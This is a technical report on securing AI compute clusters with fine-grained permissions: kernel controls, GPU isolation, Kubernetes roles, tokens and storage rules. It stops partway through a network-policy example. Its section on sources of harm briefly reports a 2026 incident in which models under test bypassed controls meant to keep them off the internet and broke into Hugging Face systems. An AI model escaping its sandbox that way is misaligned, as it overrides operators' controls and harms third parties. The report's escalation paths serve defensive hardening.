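# Fine-grained permissions and configuration controls for securing AI compute clusters

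## What an AI process can reach on a compute cluster

An AI compute cluster is a group of networked computers that an organisation runs as one system, with shared storage, scheduling and services, to train AI models and serve them to users. Each computer is a node, and most nodes have accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Many people and programs use a cluster at the same time, and permissions determine what each of them may do. A permission is a rule that lets a named identity perform a named action on a named resource, such as letting one training job read one folder. Permissions are fine-grained when they distinguish between individual jobs and folders, and coarse when they cover whole machines or projects.

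The argument for fine-grained permissions is least privilege, the principle that each program and user gets only the permissions its task needs. A program that goes wrong, or that an intruder takes over, can then do little damage. The argument against them is that somebody has to write the rules correctly and keep them current, and that the software enforcing them has flaws of its own. Both arguments depend on what an AI process needs to reach and what else it can reach. An AI process here means any running program that trains a model, serves it, or carries out actions the model chooses.

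### One job's path through the cluster

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards high-performance computers as basic infrastructure for large-scale AI training, according to *NIST draft recommends cybersecurity controls for 'high-performance computing systems'* (Livesay, 2025). NIST's reference layout for these computers has four zones, and a job interacts with all of them. *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) lists the zones as access, management, computing and data storage.

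A researcher logs in through the access zone and submits a job, which is a request that specifies a program, its data and the number of accelerators it needs. A scheduler in the management zone, commonly Kubernetes or Slurm, then picks the nodes. Kubernetes places containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from others on a node but normally share its operating-system kernel. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, queues batch jobs and starts them when enough nodes are free.

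*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's Vela cluster, where one training job ran on 768 GPUs. Each Vela node holds eight GPUs, so that single job was active on 96 computers at once. Vela runs OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, and researchers bring their own containers without having to coordinate with the administrators. The people who set the permissions therefore may not know what software the containers hold.

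About 2% of Vela's nodes crashed in an average month. At that rate, a job on 96 nodes would have about two node crashes a month, and the job manager restarts it automatically from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Because nobody is there to type a password when the job restarts, its credentials (the tokens or keys that prove its identity to other services) must be stored where software can read them. Anything that takes over the job can usually read them too.

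Vela's training data starts out in an object store, a large and cheap service that is too slow to feed GPUs directly, so IBM put a faster 140-terabyte file system between the store and the GPUs. The file system fetches data on demand and later copies back whatever jobs write. A job with permission to write only to the file system can therefore change the object store's contents.

Most jobs also need software packages. An operator that does not want jobs to download them from the public internet can supply them from an internal server called a package mirror. OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes such a mirror in OpenAI's research environment. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, which fetched packages through the mirror. Some containers could also load web pages through a controlled cache. Many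 runs used the same credential for the mirror, so the credential alone did not show which run had sent a request.

The last resource is the network between nodes. On Vela, a GPU can read the memory of a GPU in another node through the network cards, without involving either node's operating system. For 8-megabyte messages, Gershon and colleagues measured about ten times the bandwidth of an ordinary connection. Training cluster operators will not readily give up that bandwidth, but an operating system's rules for ordinary traffic do not cover this path.

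### Training runs, inference servers and agents

An inference server is a program that holds a finished model and uses it to answer requests. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to act over many steps. Their needs differ from a training run's in most of the ways that matter for permissions.

| | Training run | Inference server | Agent that executes code it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
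| Reads | Training data, code, earlier checkpoints | Model weights, users' requests | Whatever files the task turns out to involve |
| Writes | Checkpoints and logs | Replies and logs | Source files, new programs, test results |
| Network | Fast links to the other nodes of the same job | Incoming requests, often through a gateway | Package mirror, sometimes a browser or outside services |
| Credentials | Storage | Storage, mainly at start-up | Code repositories, packages, any service the task uses |
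| Actions | The same few, repeated for days or weeks | The same few, for as long as it runs | New ones in each run |

An administrator can list in advance what a training run or an inference server needs, and check the list by watching one run. Training and inference still need different rules. A training run reads large amounts of data but has little reason to communicate with unknown parties, while an inference server needs only one model but takes input from anyone with an account. IBM runs its production inference on separate clusters because, according to Gershon and colleagues, the two have "distinct security and scaling requirements". It also constantly moves nodes between training and inference as demand changes. Rules tied to a machine would go out of date with every move, which is a reason to tie them to the job's identity instead.

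An agent's behavior is harder to describe in advance because the model chooses its commands at run time. OpenAI wanted its agents to have a usable computer, with a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages, and it controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The strictness of the rules varied by workload. Some runs had no internet access or tools, while others needed to browse, so a rule that suits one agent's task can block another's.

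### Identity and ambient authority

Permissions are granted to identities, so the identity a process runs under determines what it may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), still the usual starting point in this field, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and treats it as the unit of accountability. On a cluster, a principal may be a person's account or a service account, which belongs to a program. Under Slurm, a job typically runs as the person who submitted it, so it has all of that person's file permissions, including those for unrelated projects.

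This is ambient authority, the power a program holds because of who launched it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to doors that have no keys and open automatically for recognised people. File permissions in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system checks which account the program runs under, then allows or refuses the request.

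Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. `cp` receives the two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must run with permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell opens both files first and passes the program open file descriptors, so `cat` needs access only to those two files. In practice it still runs with the user's full authority, because Unix grants that to every program the user starts. An AI agent's command line inherits authority in the same way, and the agent writes the commands that use it.

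Giving each process its own identity would reduce the problem, but it is awkward for systems that keep a list of authorised users for each resource. Miller and colleagues point out that someone has to keep these lists up to date, which is manageable for employees but very hard for thousands of short-lived processes. Administrators therefore tend to group processes under broad accounts.

A process can also affect more than its own permissions cover. Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, Bob can learn its contents even though no rule lets him open it. The corresponding terms for a cluster are direct reach, which is everything a process may use under its own permissions, and transitive reach, which is everything it can affect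 through services that act for it or that it takes over. If a container has no route to the internet, the internet is outside its direct reach. If the container can send requests to a package mirror that does have a route, the internet may be in its transitive reach, depending on what the mirror can be made to fetch. An audit of the permissions alone can sometimes establish that a process could never reach a resource. Otherwise it shows only that the process might, and the answer depends on how the programs in between behave. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether least privilege should mean the least permission or the least authority, and considered the difference enormous.

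### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

Saltzer had drawn up a first list of five principles in 1974 from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). The paper of 1975 has eight:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. Administrators now call this deny by default.
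- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Open design: depend on secret keys, never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that different people or programs can hold them.
- Least privilege: run every program and user with the smallest set of privileges that completes the job.
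- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, since each shared part is a possible path between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make the controls easy enough that people apply them correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings and expected designs to violate some of them. For example, a package mirror helps keep containers off the internet, but it is also the kind of shared mechanism that the seventh principle discourages.

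Least privilege conflicts most directly with economy of mechanism, the principle of keeping protection software small and simple. A hypothetical cluster with 200 job identities, 100 storage folders and three actions (read, write, delete) has 60,000 possible permissions. Least privilege requires a correct decision on each, while a coarse scheme with a few project groups requires a few dozen decisions. The software that stores and checks the decisions grows as well. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this software small because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, when users do not try forbidden paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which works only for small programs. They acknowledged that least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have used the privilege.

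Narrow permissions conflict with psychological acceptability because people find them hard to specify correctly. A researcher who thinks "my job reads the March data set" has to express this as storage paths, account names and lists of actions. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors wherever users must translate their intentions into a very different language, and narrower rules require more of this translation. Permissions tend to become too broad because researchers complain when a missing permission stops a job within minutes, while an unnecessary one can go unnoticed for years.

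In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". On that reading, the profession adopted least privilege, which adds rules, while neglecting the simplicity that keeps those rules checkable.

### Four sources of harm and the net gain in security

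Harm on a cluster can come from an outside attacker, a dishonest employee, an AI that acts outside its task, or an accident. A given rule does not work equally well against all of them.

An outside attacker must first get in, for example through a flaw in an inference server or with a stolen credential, and can then reach whatever the server process or credential could reach. That may include model weights, algorithms and training data, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists among the things thieves may want. A dishonest employee already has a valid identity. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and no rule can withhold the access that the employee's work requires. Because AI developers often rent their clusters, the employee may work for the company that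 owns the machines rather than for the developer.

A third, newer source is an agent that uses legitimately granted tools in ways its operator did not intend. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Accidents, such as a script deleting the wrong folder, are the most ordinary source. The original argument for least privilege is also strongest for accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle primarily as a limit on the damage from accident or error, and blocking an accident does not set off a search for another way in. With the other three sources it can, so a rule's value against them depends on what else is within reach.

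Because narrow rules can do harm as well as prevent it, their worth is a difference. The net gain in security, over some period and compared with the permissions a cluster already has, is

**N = P − (R + C + W)**

where P is the expected harm that the new rules prevent, R the expected harm from rules that are wrong, C the expected harm from flaws in the new enforcement code, and W the expected harm from workarounds, the shortcuts people take to get past the rules. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. R belongs in the sum because denial of use is a breach of security in Saltzer and Schroeder's scheme, alongside the release and the alteration of information, and a rule that wrongly stops a legitimate job has a similar effect. Staff time for writing the rules is a cost too, but it leaves the cluster no less secure and stays outside the formula.

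Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster has a 4% chance per year of a theft or deletion that costs $10 million, and that narrow permissions would lower the chance to 1%. P is 3% of $10 million, or $300,000 a year. Wrong rules stop ten jobs a year, each costing $8,000 in lost accelerator time, so R is $80,000. The enforcement code adds a 0.2% chance per year of a flaw that exposes the whole cluster and costs $20 million, so C is $40,000. Some researchers get around the rules by sharing a broad credential, which adds a 0.5% chance per year of the $10 million loss, so W is $50,000. Subtracting R, C and W from P leaves a net gain of $130,000 a year.

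If the shared credential spreads until it adds 2% instead of 0.5%, W rises to $200,000 and the net gain becomes a loss of $20,000, even though no rule has changed. C is likely to be the term with the least evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long an attacker must search for an implementation error.

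## Limits on a process and the machine it runs on

The finest-grained permissions on a cluster apply within a single node, where the operating-system kernel controls access to memory, files, devices and the network. A process asks for access by making a system call, which the kernel either carries out or refuses. Most AI clusters run Linux, whose developers have added controls on system calls one at a time over several decades. These controls overlap, and each checks a different part of the request.

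### Opening a file or a connection, step by step

Suppose a training program in a container opens the file `/data/march/part-001`.

1. The program puts the number of the system call, some flags and the memory address of the file name into the processor's registers, and the processor switches to the kernel.
2. If the process has a seccomp filter, the kernel runs it on the call number and the raw register values. The filter can recognise an attempt to open a file but cannot read which file.
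3. The kernel looks up the name in the process's mount namespace, the set of directories visible inside the container. If the file is not there, the call fails.
4. The kernel compares the process's user and group IDs with the permissions on the file and on each directory above it. Certain capabilities, which are separate pieces of the administrator's power, let a process skip this comparison.
5. If the file stands for a device, such as a GPU, the kernel checks the device list of the process's control group.
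6. The kernel calls its security modules, usually SELinux or AppArmor and sometimes Landlock as well. Any of them can refuse, and none can reverse an earlier refusal.
7. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses for later reads and writes.

*Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes the framework that connects the modules to the kernel. Kernel developers placed hooks at critical points in the kernel's code. Each hook calls outside checking functions, which the modules supply. The framework provides no extra security until a module uses it.

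The kernel does most of its checking when a process opens a file. It checks read and write permission then, not at each later read or write (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A process that restricts itself after opening a file therefore keeps its access to that file, and can also pass the open descriptor to another process.

A process makes two system calls to open an outgoing connection. The first creates a socket, the kernel's endpoint for network traffic. Its arguments are plain numbers, so a seccomp filter can block whole types of socket. The second passes a pointer to the remote address, which seccomp cannot follow, so the filter cannot block connections by address. SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock can check the connection at this second call. User IDs do little to restrict outgoing connections, because Linux lets any user open an ordinary one. The container's network namespace determines which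 network interfaces and routes the container has, and the node's firewall can filter its packets.

### User IDs, capabilities, namespaces and control groups

Traditional Unix had two levels of privilege. A process running as user 0, called root, bypassed all permission checks, and every other process was subject to all of them. Linux has since divided root's power into capabilities, and the manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41. One lets a process change the system clock, and another lets it load code into the kernel. A training job needs few of them, if any. Jobs that use fast network cards may need `CAP_IPC_LOCK`, which lets a process fix its data in place in physical memory.

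Linux capabilities divide root's powers unevenly. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting file systems, administering many device drivers, changing the device lists of control groups and dozens of other powers, and the manual page says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Kernel developers have split some functions off from it, including performance monitoring in Linux 5.8. But the manual page warns them against creating a capability for a single use, and describes the very narrow `CAP_SYS_PACCT`, which covers only process accounting, as probably a mistake. The set has to stay small enough to manage, which is the same reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for economy of mechanism.

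Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, including its own directory tree, process list, network interfaces and user IDs. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes may use, and which devices it may open. Containers mainly combine these two features. A namespace is a crude permission because a process can try to use anything that appears in its view. Salaün points out that namespaces were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them. Since Linux 3.8, a process has needed no capability to create a user namespace. Inside one, it can hold capabilities it lacks outside, so it can run kernel code that ordinary users previously could not.

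### System-call filters

Seccomp reduces the part of the kernel a program can use. Linux has several hundred system calls, many of which a given program never makes, and any of them could expose a kernel bug. A seccomp filter is a small program that runs before each call and returns an action, such as allowing the call, logging it, returning an error or killing the process. If a process has several filters, the strictest action applies. Child processes inherit the filters, so an agent cannot escape them by writing a new program and running it.

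A seccomp filter can stop a job from mounting a file system, but it cannot let the job open one data file but not another, because it cannot follow the pointer to the file name in the program's memory. The designers accepted this limit to avoid a race in which another thread changes the name after the filter checks it but before the kernel uses it. A container manager can ask the kernel to forward selected calls to it for a decision, but the race returns if the manager bases that decision on a name in the program's memory.

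A system-call filter can also let through calls it was meant to block. Some processors support more than one convention for making system calls, with different numbers for the same call, so a filter that checks the number but not the convention may miss it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox", and developers should combine it with other controls.

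### SELinux labels and AppArmor paths

SELinux and AppArmor can distinguish the March data from the April data. Both enforce mandatory access control, in which the administrator sets rules that a file's owner cannot relax. SELinux attaches a label to every process, file and network port, and its rules refer to those labels. AppArmor gives a program a profile listing the paths it may use. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* and the AppArmor project both explain that the kernel applies ordinary file permissions first, so neither module can grant access that those permissions deny.

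An SELinux rule that lets a training process read one data set could look like this, with invented label names:

`allow train_t march_data_t:file { getattr open read };`

The four parts, as a textbook chapter from Pearson sets them out, are the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of object and the permitted actions. The nearest AppArmor rule is a line inside the training program's profile:

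`/data/march/** r,`

The AppArmor line is easier to read, and it covers new files as soon as they appear under that path. The SELinux rule covers only files, and Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* shows that directories and symbolic links need their own rules even when they share the files' label. But the SELinux rule applies whichever path a process uses to reach a file, and Red Hat notes that one file can have several valid path names. If someone moves an April file into the March folder, AppArmor lets the job read it at once. Under SELinux the file normally keeps its old label, so the job cannot read it until an administrator relabels it.

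Shared storage reduces SELinux's advantage. Many network file systems do not store a label for each file, so the kernel gives everything on the mount a single label. On a cluster that keeps its training data on such a file system, a label rule may only be able to allow or deny a job access to the whole data store, while a path rule can still distinguish between folders.

The two also differ in how they treat programs that have no rules written for them. SELinux policy usually covers the whole system and denies anything it does not list. Under AppArmor, programs without a profile are restricted only by ordinary permissions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AppArmor*. This lets an administrator confine one inference server now and the rest later. For an agent, the important part of a profile is how it handles other programs the agent starts. The profile can make a new program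 inherit the same limits, switch it to another profile, or let it run unconfined. The AppArmor project warns that a profile using the plain form of the last option "provides negligible security".

AppArmor 5.0 can also restrict connections by address and port, which an SELinux port label cannot do on its own. However, according to the project's manual, AppArmor may quietly broaden such a rule if the profile declares an older set of kernel features. In the manual's example, a rule allowing connections on port 5555 of the local machine becomes one allowing stream connections to any address and port, and the log records no violation when a program uses the extra access. The manual also warns that some capabilities, such as the one for loading kernel modules, make the whole profile merely advisory.

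Neither language can express purpose, so a rule that lets a job read the March data cannot also require the job to use the data only for training.

### Landlock

An administrator has to set SELinux and AppArmor rules, but any program can restrict itself with Landlock, which has been part of Linux since version 5.13. The program lists the kinds of action the kernel should deny by default, adds exceptions for particular folders or network ports, and then applies the rules. After that it can add more rules but never remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. A process can have up to 16 layers of rules, and every layer must allow an action for it to go ahead.

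Landlock suits agents because the software that launches an agent's command line can apply it first. The agent could then, for instance, write only in its working folder and connect only to port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. Salaün describes the goal as restricting ambient rights, also called ambient authority.

Landlock's network rules specify ports, not machines, so permission for port 443 covers every web server the node can reach. In the March 2026 documentation, the rules apply only to TCP, the protocol behind most connections, and not to UDP, which carries most lookups of internet names. A patch from June 2026, *landlock*, proposes rules for UDP. Landlock also cannot yet stop a process from changing a file's owner or permissions where other controls allow it.

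Containers commonly use OverlayFS, a file system that merges several folders into one, and a Landlock rule on one of the source folders has no effect on the merged folder. The available restrictions also depend on the kernel version. Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and apply only those, so that they still run on older kernels. On a cluster with mixed kernel versions, the same agent may therefore be more tightly confined on one node than on another.

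### The shared kernel, gVisor and micro-virtual machines

The kernel enforces all these controls, and every container on the node shares it. An attacker who can exploit a kernel bug through a permitted system call may be able to change the process's user ID to 0, give it every capability and switch off the security modules. The attacker could then reach the other containers on the node and any credentials stored there. Narrow rules make such an attack less likely, because a process that can make fewer system calls can reach fewer kernel bugs, but they cannot contain an attack that succeeds.

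Two common methods put a layer between a process and the node's kernel. One is to run a second kernel as an ordinary program, as gVisor does. gVisor, an open-source project started at Google, is written in a language that prevents many memory errors. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, and a seccomp filter limits the calls it can make to the node's kernel. An attacker has to break gVisor and then find a flaw in how the node's kernel handles the few calls the filter allows.

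A micro-virtual machine gives each container its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualisation features separate this kernel from the node's, and a small program outside the virtual machine simulates a handful of devices for it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the container's kernel gains control of only that kernel, and needs a flaw in the virtualisation layer to reach the node. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for its short-lived cloud functions.

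Neither approach changes what a job may do with its credentials. A job that holds a token for the storage service can delete the same folders whether it runs in a virtual machine or a plain container.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program calls the kernel. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that under gVisor simple system calls were 2.2 times slower, large downloads 2.8 times slower and file opens 216 times slower. If opening a file normally takes, say, 2 microseconds, a software build that opens 100,000 files would spend 0.2 seconds opening them without gVisor and 43 seconds with it. gVisor's developers have since replaced both its default method of intercepting calls and the slow route to files, so these figures are a better guide to which operations slow down most than to how slow they are today. gVisor should therefore slow an agent that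 compiles software, which opens files constantly, more than a training run, which spends most of its time on GPU arithmetic.

*Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reported that a micro-virtual machine started in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of memory beyond what its contents needed. Its storage was much slower than the hardware allowed, handling about 13,000 small operations a second when the hardware could handle more than 340,000. Full virtual machines can run large training jobs with modest performance losses. IBM ran Vela's nodes as virtual machines and in 2023 reported an overhead of less than 5%.

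| Control | Cost in speed | Cost in compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, namespaces | Very small, since the kernel does these checks anyway | Programs that expect root may fail |
| Seccomp | A short program on every system call, longer with each added filter | A software update may use a call the filter blocks |
| SELinux | A lookup, usually answered from a cache of earlier decisions | Files need correct labels |
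| AppArmor | Mainly path matching when a file is opened | Profiles must match each program's paths |
| Landlock | Checks mainly at opening | Protection varies with the kernel version |
| gVisor | High for file-heavy work in 2019, low for pure computation | Some system calls and device commands are missing |
| Firecracker | Short start-up, slow storage in 2020 | Few devices, and no GPU in the 2020 design |

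### How a container gets a GPU

On a Kubernetes cluster, a program called a device plug-in reports how many GPUs each node has, and a job requests a whole number of them. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit then adds the driver's libraries, the device file of each assigned GPU, and the control devices shared by all GPU jobs on the node to the job's container. The control group's device list blocks access to the other GPUs. These controls restrict which GPUs a job can use, but not what it can do with them.

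The toolkit runs with administrator privileges and processes settings from the container image, which may come from an untrusted source. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in which an attacker could use a three-line image definition to make the toolkit load their code outside the container and take over the node. This flaw counts toward C, the harm from flaws in enforcement code, in the formula for the net gain in security.

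Once a program has opened the GPU's device file, it sends the driver commands through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for device-specific operations. Fine-grained control is largely unavailable at this point. In the basic SELinux approach, shown by a rule in the Android Open Source Project's *SELinux concepts*, `ioctl` is a single permission alongside reading and writing. SELinux can also list individual command numbers, but NVIDIA's driver puts many different operations behind one number and reads the actual command from the program's memory. A seccomp filter cannot read that memory, and SELinux does not inspect it. Landlock has one right for nearly all device commands. Salaün calls this right coarse-grained and advises granting it only on the files that need it.

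gVisor does inspect these commands. It compares them with a list and forwards the permitted ones to the node's driver. Because NVIDIA changes this interface between driver versions, gVisor supports only versions its developers have added. The permitted commands also still run in the driver inside the node's kernel, where a driver bug affects everyone on the node. Much of the GPU's work generates no system call at all, since the driver gives the program direct access to command queues and the program starts computations by writing to them.

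### Partitioned GPUs and fast interconnects

A GPU has its own memory-management hardware, which gives each process a separate address space. When jobs take turns on one GPU, these address spaces provide most of the separation between them. The jobs share the caches and memory capacity, so one job can use up memory another needs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, available on its data-centre chips since the A100, divides a GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache. The parts still depend on the same driver, unless the operator assigns them to separate virtual machines.

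Partitioning suits small inference servers and experiments. It doesn't help a training job that fills hundreds of whole GPUs. On the A100 and H100 generations, it also disables the direct transfers between GPUs that such a job relies on.

Assigning whole GPUs to a virtual machine is a stronger barrier. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of the node's memory the GPU can access. Here too, security can reduce speed. The related PCI Express access controls can force traffic between GPUs and network cards to go through the processor, which slows NVIDIA's communication software considerably, so NVIDIA advises operators to turn these controls off on machines without virtual machines.

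The fast network between nodes is even harder to control. Before a transfer, a program registers a region of memory with the network card and gives its partners a key to the region. The kernel takes part in the registration, but afterward any partner with the key can read or write the region, within the limits set at registration, without a system call on the receiving node. The network can keep jobs apart by dividing its ports into partitions, but it does not check the contents of individual transfers.

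Processes on the same node also share memory. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, passes data between its processes this way. Its developers suggest either raising the container's shared-memory limit or letting the container use the node's shared-memory namespace. The second option is convenient, but it removes one of the barriers that isolate the container from the rest of the node.

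In practice, an operator can't reliably confine anything smaller than a whole job on these paths, and the job should have its own GPUs and preferably its own nodes. In a job like the 96-node one on Vela, an attacker who controls one process could corrupt any memory that the other processes have opened to it for writing, and file permissions, labels and system-call filters on the other nodes would not apply.

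## Limits on identities, networks and storage across the cluster

A node's kernel controls only what happens on that node. When a process requests a data set or a new job from another machine, the service that receives the request must decide whether to allow it, often with only a credential to identify the sender. On a typical rented cluster, the scheduler, the network software, the storage service and the cloud provider each have their own access rules, so tightening one set leaves the others unchanged.

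### Kubernetes roles

Every request to start a job, read a setting or change a rule in Kubernetes goes to a central API server. Its role-based access control (RBAC) compares four parts of the request with the stored rules:

- Subject: the user, group or service account that sends the request.
- Verb: the action, such as get, list, create or delete.
- Resource: the kind of object, such as pods (groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) or secrets (stored credentials).
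- Namespace: the named section of the cluster that holds the object. It has nothing to do with the Linux namespaces inside a node.

A role lists verbs and resources, and a binding gives the role to subjects. For example, a role and its binding might allow the service account `eval-runner` to get and list pods in the namespace `evals`. An administrator can bind a role in one namespace or across the whole cluster.

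As Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. If a group has broad access through one binding, adding a narrower binding for one of its members does not reduce that member's access. The administrator has to find the broad binding and remove it. A wildcard in a role also covers object types that do not exist yet, so installing new software can expand the role's access.

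A rule can limit a service to a single named object, such as one configuration file that it may read and update. Rules cannot restrict the creation of objects such as pods by name, because the API server may not know the new object's name when it checks the request. A subject with permission to create pods in a namespace can therefore create any pod there, unless another control inspects the pod's specification.

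In Kubernetes, new service accounts start with almost no permissions. Its documentation ranks the ways to grant more from most to least secure, starting with a role for one application's own account and ending with full control for every account in the cluster. According to the documentation, the narrower bindings take more effort to administer.

### Permissions equivalent to administrator rights

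Several permissions that look narrow can give the holder control of a node, a namespace or the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes these among others:

| Permission | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | Mount the secrets and storage there, and run as any of its service accounts |
| Create privileged pods | Take over the node, then try to gain more from there |
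| List secrets | Read the contents of every secret, because the list includes them |
| Create persistent volumes | Mount the node's own file system in a container |
| Get on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on the node, bypassing admission checks and audit logs |
| Escalate, bind or impersonate | Create or assign roles with rights they lack, or act as another user |
| Create tokens for service accounts | Obtain working credentials for those accounts |
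| Change the labels on a namespace | Loosen its admission rules or open network paths |

A privileged container runs without most of the node's security mechanisms. A program inside it can read the node's disk, including other containers' data and the credentials of the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node. If a pod with a powerful service account runs on the same node, the program can take that account's token and use it to make requests to the API server. The Kubernetes project therefore advises operators to run powerful pods on few nodes and to keep untrusted pods off those nodes.

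The `nodes/proxy` permission is easy to misjudge because "get" normally means reading, but here it also lets a client send commands. The client can send them over a two-way connection that it opens with an ordinary GET request, and the API server checks only for "get".

Administrators do not always create these permissions. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found credentials as powerful as an administrator's in Kubernetes platforms. Most of the platforms it examined later made their infrastructure unprivileged by default, and one offered the change as an optional add-on.

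The standard "edit" role cannot view or change roles, but it can read secrets and start pods under any service account in its namespace, so its holder has the combined permissions of all those accounts. Suppose 200 jobs share a namespace and each has its own narrow account. The narrow accounts limit an intruder who takes over one job, provided the job cannot create pods. They do little against an intruder who steals the login of a researcher with the edit role, because that login can start a pod under any of the 200 accounts. The Kubernetes documentation describes boundaries within a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

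### Admission rules

RBAC checks whether a subject may create a pod. Admission controllers then check what the pod contains, before the API server stores it. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sets out three levels, which administrators usually assign by namespace:

- Privileged has no restrictions.
- Baseline rejects privileged containers, mounts of the node's file system, and pods that share the node's network, process list or shared memory. A pod may add only capabilities from a list of 13.
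- Restricted also requires containers to run as a user other than root, with a seccomp filter and no capabilities except, optionally, one for using low-numbered network ports.

Some AI jobs fail the Baseline checks. Jobs with fast network cards may need `CAP_IPC_LOCK`, which is not among the 13 capabilities Baseline allows. Baseline also rejects the PyTorch set-up that uses the node's shared-memory namespace. Kubernetes offers no standard level between Privileged and Baseline, on the grounds that needs above Baseline are usually specific to one application. The operator can write a custom rule that permits only `CAP_IPC_LOCK`. Moving the whole training namespace to Privileged takes less work, but the namespace then accepts pods that can take over a node.

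### Service accounts and short-lived credentials

A pod that names no service account gets the namespace's default account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the pod also receives a token for that account unless someone turns this off. Most training jobs don't need to call the API server, so giving them a token only adds risk.

Before version 1.22, Kubernetes gave pods tokens that never expired. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) listed several problems with them. A stolen token worked for as long as the account existed. Tokens did not specify which service they were meant for, so any service that received one could use it to pose as the pod to other services. Kubernetes also kept each token in a secret, so any program that could read the secret had all of the account's permissions. The replacement tokens specify their intended recipient, the pod they belong to and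 an expiry time. They last one hour by default and at least ten minutes.

The kubelet replaces a token after 80% of its lifetime, which is 48 minutes for a one-hour token. Somebody who copies the token at a random moment therefore has between 12 and 60 minutes to use it, or 36 on average. This short lifetime helps most when a token leaks into a log or a saved file, and less against an intruder who stays in the container and can read each new token. Automatic replacement also suits long training jobs that restart at night, since nobody has to store a permanent password for them.

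A token can remain valid for much longer than its stated lifetime. Many older programs read their token once at start-up and would have failed after an hour. To keep them working, the Kubernetes developers added a setting, on by default in their design, that makes the API server accept automatically supplied tokens for a year while reporting a lifetime of about an hour to programs. The API server still rejects such a token once its pod is deleted, but other services may accept it until it expires if they check only the signature and don't query the API server. An administrator who wants short-lived credentials has to check both the stated lifetime and the setting that extends it.

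### Cloud roles and shared storage

On a rented cluster, cloud roles control access to the contents of an object store, which Kubernetes roles do not cover. A cloud role is a set of permissions on the provider's own services. It can apply to a whole project, a single storage bucket or, with many providers, a single folder.

To connect the two systems, an administrator configures the provider to accept tokens that the cluster signs for a particular service account. When a pod presents its token, the provider checks the signature, intended recipient and account name, then issues a temporary credential for the cloud role. This avoids storing a permanent cloud key in the container image, where every user of the image could read it.

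A node often has its own cloud role, which it needs for tasks such as downloading images. On common cloud set-ups, a container can request the node's credential from a local address unless the operator blocks the request. A pod with a narrow role may then be able to use the node's much broader one.

For file systems, Kubernetes uses persistent volumes, which are pieces of storage, and claims, which are requests to use them. Kubernetes recommends that only trusted administrators create volumes and that ordinary users work through claims. A claim belongs to a namespace, and anyone who can create pods there can mount it. Data sets with different permitted readers therefore need separate namespaces or, if they are in the object store, separate cloud roles.

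The rules for the file system and the object store also have to be consistent. On a cluster like IBM's Vela, where the file system copies changes back to the object store, a job with a read-only cloud role can still change the stored data if it can write to the file system.

### Network policies

By default, a pod on a Kubernetes cluster can open connections to any address. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* gives a rule that reverses this for a namespace, and its main part is three lines long:

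```
podSelector: {}
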